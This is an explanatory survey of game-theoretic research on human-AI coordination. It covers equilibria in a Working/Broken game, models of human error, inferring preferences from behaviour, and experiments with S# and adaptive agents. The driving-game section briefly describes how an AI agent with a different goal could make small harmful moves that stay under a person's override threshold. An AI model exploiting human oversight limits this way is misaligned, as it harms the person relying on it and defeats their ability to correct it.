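The 0.9 lever is the right choice only with a partner who reasons the same way. With a self-play agent, choosing it scores 0, while guessing among the other nine levers scores 0.11 on average. Training an agent as a best response to a pool of self-play partners worked well in Overcooked, but an agent trained that way would avoid the 0.9 lever here. Which method suits a human partner depends on how people choose between the levers.

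Treutlein and colleagues also found a gap in the theory, because other-play can have several incompatible best solutions. Suppose an eleventh lever gives a reward of 0.4 at once and 0.5 a moment later. It differs from the 0.9 lever in more than its label, so relabelling can't swap them, and without discounting they give the same total reward. Separate training runs may therefore settle on different levers. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties may partly explain why other-play agents scored 8 points lower in Hanabi with separately trained partners than with partners from the same training run.

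They prove that adding a common tie-breaking rule makes other-play optimal for this problem. But zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without agreeing on an arbitrary rule. They propose instead that designers may share only general ideas about how to train an agent, not code, parameters or random seeds.

People usually share labels for their options. Asked where to meet a friend lost in New York, many can name a place that the friend is also likely to think of, which Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Numbered levers offer language models similar clues, so *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) scrambles the numbering separately for each player and keeps it fixed over repeated rounds. Boutilier described another solution for repeated play in 1999, in which the players choose at random until they match, then keep that choice. With ten equal levers, they fail nine times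 on average before matching, which is a small loss over a thousand rounds but a large one if a failure means a crash.

### Commitment, signals and a shared coin

Players who can't rely on symmetry or luck need another way to coordinate. In Working/Broken without the charge for attending, either player can solve the problem by committing to its half of the team optimum. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that in common-payoff games generally, the best equilibrium is also the Stackelberg equilibrium, whichever player leads. With the charge of 1.5, the leader also decides who benefits.

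A signal can coordinate the players without a binding commitment. If the AI agent announces that it will ask and the human player believes it, the human player's best response is to attend, and the AI agent then has no reason to do anything else. But with the charge, the human player would prefer to announce "I will ignore you", and if the two announcements conflict, the players still haven't agreed on an equilibrium. The players also need to agree on what a signal means before they start, as with the code that speeds up learning in the repeated assistance game.

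Shared randomness can divide the benefits without giving either player the lead. Let both players see the same coin at every step in Working. On heads they play (ask, attend), and on tails (act, ignore). With the charge, the values from Working are:

| Way of coordinating | AI agent | Human player |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent commits to asking | 30 | 15 |
| Human player commits to ignoring | 20 | 20 |
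| Both follow a shared coin | 25 | 17.5 |
| Each flips a separate coin | 10.2 | 4.1 |

Neither player gains by going against the shared coin flip. On heads, the human player gets 1.5 + 0.9 × 17.5 = 17.25 by attending and about 15.0 by ignoring. The result is close to the compromise the players reached earlier by taking turns, but they no longer have to track odd and even steps. The players do much worse with separate coins because their choices match only half the time.

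Shared randomness also helps with learning. Daskalakis and colleagues' algorithm needs it when the players learn separately. In the games with one controller that Farina and colleagues study, players can efficiently learn a coarse correlated equilibrium if they share a single random draw at the start, but finding one without that draw is PPAD-hard. The draw fixes both players' policies for the whole game, so it can link their choices across states.

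The timing of the draw matters when a player can leave. Suppose the human player can quit at any time for a payoff of 16. If one coin toss at the start settles the whole game, the human player gets 15 from staying after heads, so they quit. With a new toss at every step, they expect 17.25 from staying even when they have just seen heads, so they stay.

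## When the person does not choose optimally

A shared coin coordinates two players only if both do what it indicates. More generally, every equilibrium so far assumes that the human player always picks the best available action. Real people miss questions, misjudge odds and give in to temptations they meant to resist. An AI agent needs a model of these errors to predict what a person will do, and even more to work out what the person wants.

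### Quantal response over one step and over many

The usual model of imperfect choice is the logit form of quantal response, which the off-switch game used for a human player who errs less when more is at stake. If action h has an expected payoff of u(h), the person picks it with probability

P(h) = exp(λ u(h)) / Σ exp(λ u(h′)), summed over all actions h′.

The rationality parameter λ is 0 for someone who chooses at random and grows without limit as their choices approach optimal. With two actions and λ = 1, the person picks the better one 73 per cent of the time if it is worth 1 more, and 95 per cent of the time if it is worth 3 more. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value of λ estimated in one task may not suit a task with different stakes.

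In a game, u(h) also depends on how often the other player picks each action. McKelvey and Palfrey defined the quantal response equilibrium in 1995 as a pair of action probabilities that satisfy the formula for both players at once. Each player makes mistakes but correctly anticipates how often the other makes them. The players can have different values of λ, and a player with an infinite λ plays an exact best response.

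In a stochastic game, a player's mistakes also change what future states are worth. Pham, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *EvoQRE*, a paper on simulating traffic with imperfect drivers, replace u(h) with the value of taking an action now and then following the same noisy policy:

Q(s, h) = E[ R(s, h, a) + γ V(s′) ],

where V is the value under the equilibrium policies themselves. A player who expects to make mistakes tomorrow therefore values tomorrow less, and that affects today's choice.

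Take Working/Broken with the charge of 1.5 for attending, an AI agent that always asks, and a human player with λ = 1. If the human player values the future as if they would never slip again, attending is worth 15 and ignoring one question is worth 12.825. The gap of 2.175 means that they attend 90 per cent of the time. But someone who ignores one question in ten does not get 15. If p is the probability of attending, the value of Working is

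V = 1.5p / (0.145 − 0.045p),

and the gap between attending and ignoring is 1.5 + 0.045V. A lower V narrows the gap, which makes mistakes more likely and lowers V again. The process settles at p ≈ 0.888, where Working is worth about 12.7 to the human player and 25.4 to the AI agent. Missing 11 per cent of the questions loses each player about 15 per cent of the value, because half of the misses also break the job.

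| λ | Human player attends | Value to AI agent | Value to human player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.2 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 19.3 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 89% | 25.4 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 99% | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Infinite | 100% | 30 | 15 |

Asking remains the AI agent's best response because the human player always attends more than 41.5 per cent of the time. If the AI agent also has λ = 1, the players' mistakes reinforce each other. The AI agent then asks about 95 per cent of the time, the human player attends about 84 per cent of the time, and the values fall to about 22.0 and 10.5.

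Noise does not remove the other equilibrium. If the AI agent always acts alone, a human player with λ = 1 ignores it almost 99 per cent of the time, because attending gives up the payoff of 2 and still incurs the charge of 1.5. The human player then gets about 19.5. Mistakes are rarer when the AI agent acts alone, so they widen the difference between the human player's payoffs in the two equilibria from 5 to almost 7.

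Programs often produce logit choices by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. Pham and colleagues equate the resulting policy with a logit response. The two agree over a single step, but over many steps the usual version of the bonus also raises the value of any future state that offers a choice. In the example, it raises the rate of attending from 88.8 to 90.2 per cent. The difference is small here, but anyone estimating λ from behaviour has to know which version they are using.

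### Errors that push in one direction

A quantal responder still picks the better of two actions more often than the worse one. Other models can make the worse action the usual choice, because they change something other than the reliability of choices:

| Model | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Quantal response | How reliably the person picks the best action |
| Prospect theory | How the person weighs gains, losses and probabilities |
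| Hyperbolic discounting | How fast later payoffs lose weight |
| Limited depth of reasoning | What the person expects the AI agent to do |
| Risk-averse quantal response | How strongly the person guards against bad luck, as well as reliability |
| Correlated quantal response | Whether the two players' choices are independent |

Prospect theory measures outcomes from a reference point, such as what the person is used to. With the standard parameters in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics*, a gain of x counts as x^0.88 and a loss of x as −2.25 x^0.88. People in the model also give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

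Suppose that someone has to approve or refuse the action from the off-switch example, worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, without knowing which it will be. On average, approving is worth 4 and refusing 0. With a reference point of 0, the person treats the probability of the gain as 0.607 and that of the loss as 0.257. Approving is then worth

0.607 × 7.59 − 0.257 × 31.4 ≈ −3.5,

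so the person refuses. Someone who has come to expect 10 reacts differently. For them, refusing is a certain loss of 10, which counts as −17.1, while approving carries a 20 per cent risk of losing 30, which counts as −11.5. They approve. An AI agent that attributes both decisions to noise would miss that it can predict them from the person's recent experience.

Prospect theory can also leave a game without a Nash equilibrium. A player who maximises expected payoff and is indifferent between two actions is also indifferent between all mixtures of them, so will mix in whatever proportion the equilibrium requires. A prospect-theory player may prefer either action to every mixture. One remedy is to define the equilibrium by what each player believes about the other, so that nobody has to be willing to randomise. In Ochs' game, a standard test case, one player's probability of choosing their first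 action is 20 per cent in the ordinary equilibrium and about 5 per cent in the belief-based one.

*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* pairs simulated prospect-theory players with AI agents in seven small games, each repeated for 50,000 steps. Some of the simulated people learn from experience, while others know the payoffs from the start. Modelling players with prospect theory often changed their behaviour without changing who did better. In one game of matching pennies, learners chose one action nine times as often as the other, yet the payoffs stayed almost even. The paper finds no clear overall advantage for either kind of player in these simulations.

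Some of the results also have simpler explanations. Two informed players earned nothing in a coordination game, and both got the worst outcome in Chicken. Their program assumes that the other player will give way, so each acts like a Stackelberg leader with no follower. This would happen even without prospect theory. The paper also takes the absence of mixing in Crawford's counterexample as confirmation that the game has no equilibrium. But with the printed payoffs, one player's first action is always better than their second, so the game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

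### Temptation and short-sighted trust

With ordinary discounting, each extra step of waiting reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away the weight 1 / (1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then flattens, so a person's ranking of two rewards can reverse as the rewards get closer. For example, a person with k = 7.5 might choose between a doughnut worth 6 and a vegan meal worth 10 that is three steps further away. When the doughnut is ten steps away, the two are worth 0.079 and 0.102, and the person plans to have the meal. When the doughnut is one step away, they are worth 0.71 and 0.32, and the person stops for the doughnut. With ordinary discounting at γ = 0.95, the meal would be worth more at every distance.

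Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, model this kind of temptation with a driving game. As in the intervention game, the person can override the AI agent's moves, here at a personal cost c. The shortest route to a vegan restaurant passes a doughnut shop, where the person would override the agent. A detour avoids the shop but adds two steps.

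The simulated person had k = 7.5, and the AI agent knew neither k nor c at the start. When c was 0.2 or less, the person overrode every move they disagreed with, so the AI agent could not help. When c was between 0.21 and about 0.4, they refused to drive straight past the doughnuts but accepted the detour, which the AI agent learned to take after a few overrides. When c was higher, they let it take the shortest route.

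The person in this game also has a limited depth of reasoning. They assume that from the next step onward, the AI agent will do whatever they themselves would do. They therefore override an action a only if

V*(s) − Q*(s, a) > c,

where V* and Q* are the values they would expect from driving themselves. This makes the person easy to help, because two extra steps are not worth an override. It also makes them easy to lead astray. With c = 0.21, an AI agent with a different goal could make ten moves that each lose the person 0.2, for a total loss of 2, without triggering an override.

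Level-k models describe limited reasoning more generally. A level-0 player chooses at random, and each higher level plays a best response to a partner one level below. In Working/Broken with the charge, a level-1 AI agent asks, and a level-1 human player ignores it because attending to a level-0 partner, which asks half the time, gains nothing on average. A level-2 human player expects the AI agent to ask and so attends, while a level-2 AI agent expects to be ignored and acts alone. The choices keep alternating from level to level. An AI agent that mistakes a level-1 human player for a level-2 one will ask and be ignored every time, and both will get 0. The AI agent would avoid this if it accurately estimated how often the person attends, even without knowing how deeply they reason.

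### Why risk aversion can make an equilibrium easier to find

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, combine noisy choice with a dislike of risk. Consider a single step of Working/Broken with the charge, and suppose that the AI agent asks 80 per cent of the time. Attending then pays the human player 1.5 or −1.5, with an average of 0.9. Ignoring pays 0 or 2, with an average of 0.4. One standard risk-adjusted value is

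−(1/τ) ln E[ exp(−τ × payoff) ],

where a larger τ means a stronger dislike of risk. With τ = 1, attending is worth −0.07 and ignoring 0.19, so the ranking reverses. With logit noise and λ = 1, the human player now attends 43 per cent of the time instead of 62.

The same value can also be interpreted as if an imaginary adversary could change how often the AI agent asks, with a penalty for moving away from the true rate. This interpretation explains the computational result. When the human player considers attending, the adversary lowers the rate from 80 per cent to about 17 per cent. A risk-averse quantal response equilibrium is a pair of policies in which each player does as well as possible against their own adversary, given the noise in their choices.

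Finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, and the amount of noise needed to make a quantal response equilibrium easy to find depends on the payoffs. Mazumdar and colleagues get a condition that does not depend on the payoffs. They treat the two adversaries as players, which gives a four-player game. Each original player's adversary loses whatever that player gains from the original payoffs, so these payoffs cancel and leave only the penalties and the noise. With enough noise, the four-player game behaves like a zero-sum game. Simple learning rules can then find a coarse correlated equilibrium, and averaging each original player's choices in it gives the equilibrium they want.

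For two players, the condition is

ε₁ε₂ ≥ ξ₁ξ₂,

where εᵢ is the amount of noise in player i's choices and ξᵢ depends on how player i treats risk. With the risk measure above and a form of noise known as a log barrier, ξᵢ is 1/τᵢ, so the condition becomes ε₁τ₁ × ε₂τ₂ ≥ 1. One player's noise or risk aversion can make up for a shortage in the other. But an AI agent that makes no mistakes has ε = 0, so the guarantee fails however noisy or cautious the person is. A designer who wants the guarantee has to build some noise and caution into the AI agent as well.

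The result extends to stochastic games with a fixed number of steps, where players also guard against bad luck in the environment. It requires that players not be averse to the randomness in their own choices. If they are, an equilibrium may not exist, as can also happen under prospect theory.

Mazumdar and colleagues also show that, with suitable parameters inside the easy region, the model reproduces people's average play in 13 laboratory games to within 1 per cent. This shows that the condition doesn't exclude realistic behaviour. It doesn't show that people reason as the model assumes, because average play in a game with two actions per player comes down to two numbers, one for each player, and the model has four parameters to match them.

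### Errors that go together

Quantal response equilibrium treats the players' mistakes as independent. Zhao and colleagues drop this assumption in their correlated quantal response equilibrium of October 2026. It starts from correlated equilibrium, which is stricter than the coarse version because no player can gain by switching even after hearing the device's recommendation. Zhao and colleagues let players gain a little by switching. If ρ is the probability of each joint action, then for each player, each recommended action a and each alternative ã, they require

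Σ ρ(a, other) × [ u(ã, other) − u(a, other) ] ≤ slack, summed over the other player's actions.

Many distributions usually satisfy these conditions. The model predicts the one with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread, so each choice of slack gives exactly one prediction.

That selection rule can give odd results. In a single step of Working/Broken without the charge, the model with zero slack predicts (ask, attend) 25 per cent of the time, (act, ignore) 32 per cent, and each of the two mismatches 21 per cent. The players fail to coordinate more than 40 per cent of the time, even though they never gain by disobeying the device. With a slack of 0.25 or more, the model predicts that all four combinations are equally likely.

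Zhao and colleagues compared this model with the logit version on twelve two-player games that Selten and Chmura had tested with people in 2008. They also collected 201,600 one-shot decisions in these games from six of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. They measured the mismatch between predicted and observed play by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

| Players | Correlated model | Logit model | Difference |
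|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.0040 | 0.0093 | 57% lower |
| Two AI models | 0.235 | 0.243 | 3% lower |
| A person and an AI model | 0.100 | 0.089 | 13% higher |

No person actually played against an AI model. The researchers built the mixed data by multiplying people's choice frequencies by those of the models, which removes any correlation by construction. The last row therefore shows how well each formula fits independent choices, and not how people and AI agents behave together. (Experiments in which people do play against algorithms come up in the next section.)

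The correlated model also fits four parameters in these games, a separate slack for each action of each player, while the logit model fits one. With a single slack for everyone, the correlated model's mismatch for two people is 0.0072, still about 23 per cent lower than the logit model's. All the comparisons fit and test the models on the same data, so part of the remaining advantage may not carry over to new games.

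Both models describe AI play far less well than human play, and the correlated model's mismatch is almost 60 times as large for AI play as for human play. In larger games, the correlated model fitted better for 111 of 147 pairs of AI models and the logit model for 24, while the other 12 were undecided. Because the correlated model favours spread-out predictions, it did badly in some games where strong AI models almost always played the exact equilibrium. A theory of human error may be the wrong place to start for an AI agent that makes few errors or makes them for other reasons.

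### Preferences or mistakes

These models predict behaviour from known payoffs. An AI agent in an assistance game must instead infer the payoffs from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot determine them. The paper models a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. The AI agent sees only the policy p(R).

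Suppose that a person attends to nine questions in ten. In a one-step logit model, this determines only the product of λ and the difference in value between attending and ignoring, which must be ln 9, or about 2.2. Two very different people fit:

| | λ | Attending compared with ignoring | Chance of attending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes being asked, usually chooses well | 1 | Worth 2.2 more | 90% |
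| Dislikes being asked, usually chooses badly | −1 | Worth 2.2 less | 90% |

A helpful AI agent should keep asking the first person and stop asking the second. Watching them in more situations does not help the agent tell them apart, because they act the same way in every situation. For any planner p, define the opposite planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the opposite planner with opposite preferences always does what p does with the original preferences.

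The second person seems absurd, but preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out such a person. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds only a few symbols to the program, so the explanation with the opposite preferences is almost as simple.

Some useless explanations are even simpler. One assumes that the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward, so nobody ever makes a mistake. A realistic explanation has to include many details of human error. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence what they will pay for goods, and this seems to affect chocolate more than wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue, but do not prove, that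 any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the useless ones.

If no reward can be ruled out, then whatever policy the AI agent follows, its loss could be at least half the maximum possible under any policy. For example, with two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, choosing the wrong action can lose 2. Choosing each action with equal probability limits the expected loss to 1, and no other policy guarantees a smaller loss.

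The AI agent needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a claim about what counts as reasonable behaviour or a likely preference. Observation cannot supply such a claim. Requiring λ to be positive is one normative assumption, and it rules out the second person in the table. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about who is making a mistake. The theorem does not affect an AI agent that only predicts behaviour, since both people in the table attend 90 per cent of the time.

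### How far a slightly wrong model can mislead

A normative assumption can rule out absurd explanations and still be somewhat wrong. In the quantal response example, the human player attends to 88.8 per cent of questions. From that rate, an AI agent that knows λ = 1 and everything else except the charge for attending can infer the correct charge of 1.5. If it assumes λ = 1.2, it infers 1.75. If it has the right λ but assumes that the person considers only the current step, it infers 0.93. Misjudging how far ahead the person looks causes a larger error here than overestimating λ by 20 per cent.

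These errors are moderate, but when an AI agent is choosing between a few explanations, a small error can reverse the conclusion. Suppose its human model holds that supervisors who care about risk approve 60 per cent of requests, and that those who don't care approve 80 per cent. The real supervisor cares but is tired and approves more than the model expects. Starting from even odds, these are the typical results after 1,000 requests:

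| Supervisor approves | AI agent's conclusion | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Cares about risk | About 700 to 1 |
| 72% | Does not care about risk | About 465,000 to 1 |

The human model is wrong by 10 percentage points in the first row and by 12 in the second. The conclusion changes at about 70.7 per cent, and more data makes the AI agent more certain whether the supervisor is above or below that figure. Overlapping evidence can mislead a person in a similar way, as in the X-ray example, but here the observations are independent and the likelihoods are wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 warning by Milli and colleagues that a misspecified model of this kind can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

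### Better models of error

One response is to add specific biases to the model of the person. In 2015 work cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting. The driver who plans a vegan meal and then stops for a doughnut shows why this helps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, stopping implies the doughnut is worth at least 86 per cent as much as the meal, and planning the meal implies it is worth at most 86 per cent. Under a model limited to ordinary discounting and noise, the driver will therefore tend to appear nearly indifferent. Hyperbolic discounting explains both choices even if the doughnut is worth only 60 per cent as much as the meal. This method accounts only for biases that the modeller has thought to include.

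A program can also learn the planner from data. One method, which Armstrong and Mindermann describe as a promising first attempt, starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. Other methods train on people whose reward the researchers already know, such as Minecraft players who each had a blueprint. The first method assumes that real people are close to noisily rational, and the others assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes when nobody has told them what to want. The data can't test either assumption.

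A third approach is to stay uncertain about the human model. Çelikok and colleagues give the AI agent a probability distribution over possible biases and override costs, which it updates whenever the person overrides or accepts a move. In one simulation, the person overestimated how often diagonal moves fail. The AI agent worked out the bias within about 10 of 100 steps and did better than either the person alone or an AI agent that ignored the person's beliefs. When the AI agent had the wrong beliefs instead, it used the person's overrides to learn a better policy. The simulated people always matched one of the models the AI agent was considering, so these tests do not show what happens when the true bias is not among them.

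Even a correct model of the person may not be enough to help them. In another example from the paper, a rover can test distant rocks accurately, but its human operator believes that the sensor works only at close range. The AI agent could repeat each measurement until the operator was convinced, but this might take longer than driving to every rock.

An AI agent that was uncertain about its model of the supervisor would avoid the false confidence in the approval example. If it allows for tired supervisors who care about risk but approve 72 per cent of requests, the data fit them much better than the 80 per cent expected of someone who doesn't care. But if it also allows for supervisors who don't care and approve 72 per cent, the data favour neither explanation, and the AI agent's odds don't change.

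The driving game avoids this difficulty because Çelikok and colleagues decide in advance that the vegan meal is the right goal and the doughnut is a lapse. This is reasonable because the person in the story asked for help with eating healthily and regrets the doughnut afterwards. A driver who says nothing and stops for a doughnut every day might have the same weakness or might prefer doughnuts.

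## What happens when people play with machines

Experimenters can largely avoid the problem of unknown preferences by paying people according to their results. They then know roughly what each outcome is worth to a participant and can calculate the equilibria in advance. An AI agent that plays its half of a Markov perfect equilibrium assumes that its partner responds only to the current state. Experiments in which people play with other people are a useful starting point because they show whether people do this even with each other.

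### Two states and a long memory

Vespa and Wilson (2017), in *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games*, tested this with a game about as small as Working/Broken. Two people each choose to cooperate or defect, and the state is either Low or High. The game starts in Low, moves to High only if both cooperate, and returns to Low only if both defect.

| | Payoffs in Low | Payoffs in High |
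|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 100 each | 200 each |
| One defects | 125 to the defector, 30 to the other | 280 to the defector, 130 to the other |
| Both defect | 60 each | 190 each |

The game continues after each step with probability 0.75, which works like a discount factor of 0.75. In the only symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium, both players cooperate in Low and defect in High, so the state keeps switching between the two. Each player's expected total payoff is then about 554 starting from Low and 606 starting from High.

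Cooperating in both states would be worth 700 starting from Low and 800 starting from High, but it is not a Markov perfect equilibrium. A partner who responds only to the state would keep cooperating in High whatever happened, so the other player could defect and collect 280 at every step. Players who remember past moves can prevent this by returning to the Markov pattern after any defection. Defecting in High is then worth 280 + 0.75 × 606, or about 734, which is less than 800.

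Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, played 15 of these games each, with anonymous partners who changed from game to game. Eight versions of the experiment had at least 42 participants each, and participants earned $19 on average. In the main version, only about a fifth of the sequences of choices fitted the Markov perfect equilibrium. Most participants tried to reach the better outcomes with strategies that depended on what their partner had done. This remained true when the researchers changed a payoff, changed the transition rule or added small random variations to the payoffs.

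People cooperated much less when their choices no longer affected the next state. They played the Markov perfect equilibrium more often when their choices no longer affected the partner's immediate payoff. In Working/Broken, each player's choice affects both the partner's payoff and the next state, so these results suggest that people would use their memory there too.

An AI agent can do worse than it needs to if it plays the Markov equilibrium with a person who cooperates until the agent defects in High, then returns to the Markov pattern. Starting from Low, the agent gets about 651 and the person about 538, when each could have had 700.

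Vespa and Wilson (2019), in *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games*, compared three ways for the state to change: through the players' choices, at random, or not at all within a game. They combined each with an easy and a difficult set of payoffs. In the difficult set, defecting against a cooperator in the High state paid 50 cents more, and the cooperator got 50 cents less. Defecting in every state was the only Markov perfect equilibrium in all six versions, so Markov perfection predicts the same behavior in all of them.

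With the difficult payoffs, cooperation in both states could be an equilibrium only if the players' choices controlled the state. As predicted, cooperation hardly changed from the easy to the difficult payoffs when choices controlled the state, but it dropped sharply under the other two rules.

Experience in one state also affected behaviour in the other. In the versions with a fixed state, the Low game was identical under both sets of payoffs, and people initially played it the same way. As the session went on, those who also played the difficult High game began to cooperate less in Low. A model that solves the two games separately would not predict this. The experiment did not involve machines, but someone whose AI agent has let them down in one kind of task might likewise become less cooperative in another.

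The Markov assumption seems to work better in larger games. Vespa and Wilson cite several experiments with many states in which Markov strategies described behaviour well. An earlier version of their 2017 paper also reports more Markov play with a richer set of states. In *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition*, Salz and Vespa (2020) had people play a game about entering and leaving a market. When they assumed a Markov perfect equilibrium to predict behaviour under changed conditions, the errors due to collusion were modest. Rules based on history may be harder to establish when there are many situations to cover. Shared work usually has far more than two states, so the two-state experiments may overstate how much people's memory matters in practice.

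### An algorithm that makes offers and threats

Cooperation with a machine is harder when the players' interests partly conflict. In *Understanding Human-AI Cooperation Through Game-Theory and Reinforcement Learning Models*, Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues describe an algorithm called S# (pronounced "S sharp") as able to cooperate with both people and programs. Its designers, who published it in 2018, built it for repeated stochastic games, in which each round is a small stochastic game that runs from a starting state to a goal.

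S# starts by looking for compromises. It temporarily treats the two players as one planner whose reward is

ω × (its own payoff) + (1 − ω) × (the partner's payoff),

which turns each round into an MDP. Different weights ω lead to different compromises. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. A weight of 0.5 gives mutual cooperation, 0.9 gives S# the 5, and 0.1 gives the partner the 5. Mutual cooperation is the best plan for any weight between 0.4 and 0.6. S# also considers alternating between two plans from round to round.

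S# selects five compromises from these plans and makes two strategies out of each. One follows the compromise, and the other also punishes a partner who departs from it until the partner has lost whatever they gained. Three more strategies, including one that guarantees the highest possible minimum payoff and one that learns a best response, bring the total to 13.

S# keeps a target payoff and chooses only among strategies that could reach it. It follows one for several rounds, then moves the target towards the payoff it received. It therefore tends to stay with an arrangement that works, even if another might give a slightly higher payoff.

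S++, a version without messages, did consistently well in a comparison of 25 algorithms over games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. It was less successful with people, and across four games it and its human partners reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. The designers defined this outcome as the one that maximises the product of the players' gains over what each could guarantee alone. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either.

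S# adds messages from a fixed list, which both players can send at the start of a round. It can propose a plan, threaten to punish the partner for departing from it, praise the partner or tell them they are forgiven. When the partner proposes a plan, S# favours strategies that fit it, as long as those strategies could reach S#'s target. If the partner keeps breaking their own proposals, S# gives their proposals less weight.

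The designers ran three studies with 220 people and 472 repeated games. In the last study, which used three games, participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a program. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. The two kinds of pair cooperated about equally often. Many participants could not tell S# from a person.

Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did, or a person and S#. Even without messages, the S# pairs did about as well as people who could exchange them. People were more likely than S# to abandon cooperation after it had begun, which almost always lowered their own payoff, and a sizeable share of them broke promises. S#'s messages describe its planned actions, so its actions usually match them.

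The messages were not binding and carried no penalty, so they did not directly change any payoff. They helped the players settle on one of many possible arrangements, as the announcements in Working/Broken could. But the doubling comes from games with a single step per round, and there is less evidence from games with several. In one of those, about sharing a set of blocks, an early version that could send messages but not respond to them earned substantially more with people when it sent messages than when it didn't. In all the games, both players could see everything relevant, which an AI agent in ordinary work can't count on.

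### Learning agents without messages

Schelble and colleagues paired 226 people, recruited online, with one of three reinforcement learning algorithms. Each person played three ten-turn games of either the prisoner's dilemma or Hawk-Dove and received $1 for about ten minutes. In Hawk-Dove, each player gets 0 if both are peaceful and −2 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 1 and the other gets −1.

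Cooperation was significantly higher in Hawk-Dove than in the prisoner's dilemma, which fits the equilibria of the one-shot games. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the partner does, so neither player cooperates in equilibrium. In Hawk-Dove, a player who expects an attack loses less by staying peaceful, and in the symmetric equilibrium each player attacks half the time.

Pairs with a deep Q-network, which learns the long-run value of each action, cooperated more than pairs with the other two algorithms. The study measured the cooperation of the whole pair, so the difference may come at least partly from the algorithm's own choices rather than from how people treated it. People playing thirty turns for a dollar also have little reason to build a reputation. The agents were not language models and could only choose from a list of phrases or stay silent, whereas a language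 model could discuss a compromise in ordinary English.

### Whoever adjusts more slowly leads

Messages help players settle on an arrangement, but the speed at which an AI agent adjusts can also determine the outcome. Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, gave people a simple task. They moved a cursor to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible. The size of the circle showed their cost, which depended on both the cursor and a number or pair of numbers controlled by an AI agent. The agent had its own cost and kept adjusting its action to reduce it:

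new m = m − α × (slope of the agent's cost at the current h and m),

where h is the human player's action, m is the agent's, and α is the adaptation rate. At α = 0, the agent stayed at its Nash equilibrium action. At α = 1, it played a best response at every step.

Each version of the experiment had 30 participants, recruited through the website Prolific and paid about $12 an hour. They did four 25-second trials at each of five adaptation rates. In the main version, both players controlled two numbers. The human's action was −0.25 on both numbers at the Nash equilibrium and +0.25 on both at the Stackelberg equilibrium with the human as leader.

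With α = 0.001, people typically ended near the Nash equilibrium. With α = 0.1, they ended near the Stackelberg equilibrium, and with α = 0.01, they ended about halfway between the two. Their costs fell as the agent became faster.

The payoffs were the same in every trial. What changed was how quickly the agent adjusted to the person's movements. If each player uses the same value for both of its numbers, x for the human player and y for the agent, the human player's cost is approximately

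x² + 0.37xy + 1.05y² + 0.45x + 1.89y,

and the agent's best response is y = −0.53x. At the Nash equilibrium, x is −0.25, y is about 0.13, and the human player's cost is about 0.21. Suppose the person now moves the cursor to x = −0.15. If the agent stays where it is, the cost rises slightly, to about 0.22, so the person moves back. If the agent responds at once, y falls to 0.08 and the cost falls to about 0.11, so the person keeps going. The cost reaches its minimum of about −0.07 at x = 0.25.

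With a fast agent, people learn what each action leads to once the agent has responded. A Stackelberg leader also takes this response into account, but the participants made no commitment and nobody had explained the agent's rule to them. With a slow agent, they see only the immediate effect of their own movement, which leads to the Nash equilibrium.

The length of a trial also matters. If the agent updated 60 times per second, the rate at which data were recorded, it would close half the gap to its best response in about 12 seconds at α = 0.001, 1 second at 0.01 and a tenth of a second at 0.1. In a 25-second trial, people had little chance to discover how the agent with α = 0.001 would eventually respond, but over a month they might learn to lead it too.

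Isa and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simulation, but only when the simulated person experimented. If both players use gradient descent on their own costs, changing α alone does not change where they can settle. The simulated person instead tries two nearby actions, gives the agent a few steps to respond to each, and moves towards the better one. In a larger game, with 64 numbers for the human player and 128 for the agent, this rule again led to the Nash equilibrium with a slow agent and the Stackelberg equilibrium with a fast one.

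Giving people more information moved them back towards the Nash equilibrium. Another 30 participants saw a map of what their cost would be at nearby cursor positions if the agent stayed where it was, so the map pointed them towards the Nash action. An interface that shows people the immediate consequences of each option could similarly discourage them from finding out how the AI agent would adapt.

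The agent's own cost was lowest at α = 0.01. Its ideal outcome lies halfway between the two equilibria, and its costs at the two are almost equal. A developer who set the speed to benefit the agent would therefore choose a different value from one who wanted the person to do well. The experiment held the speed fixed in each trial, so it does not show what happens when either player adjusts it strategically.

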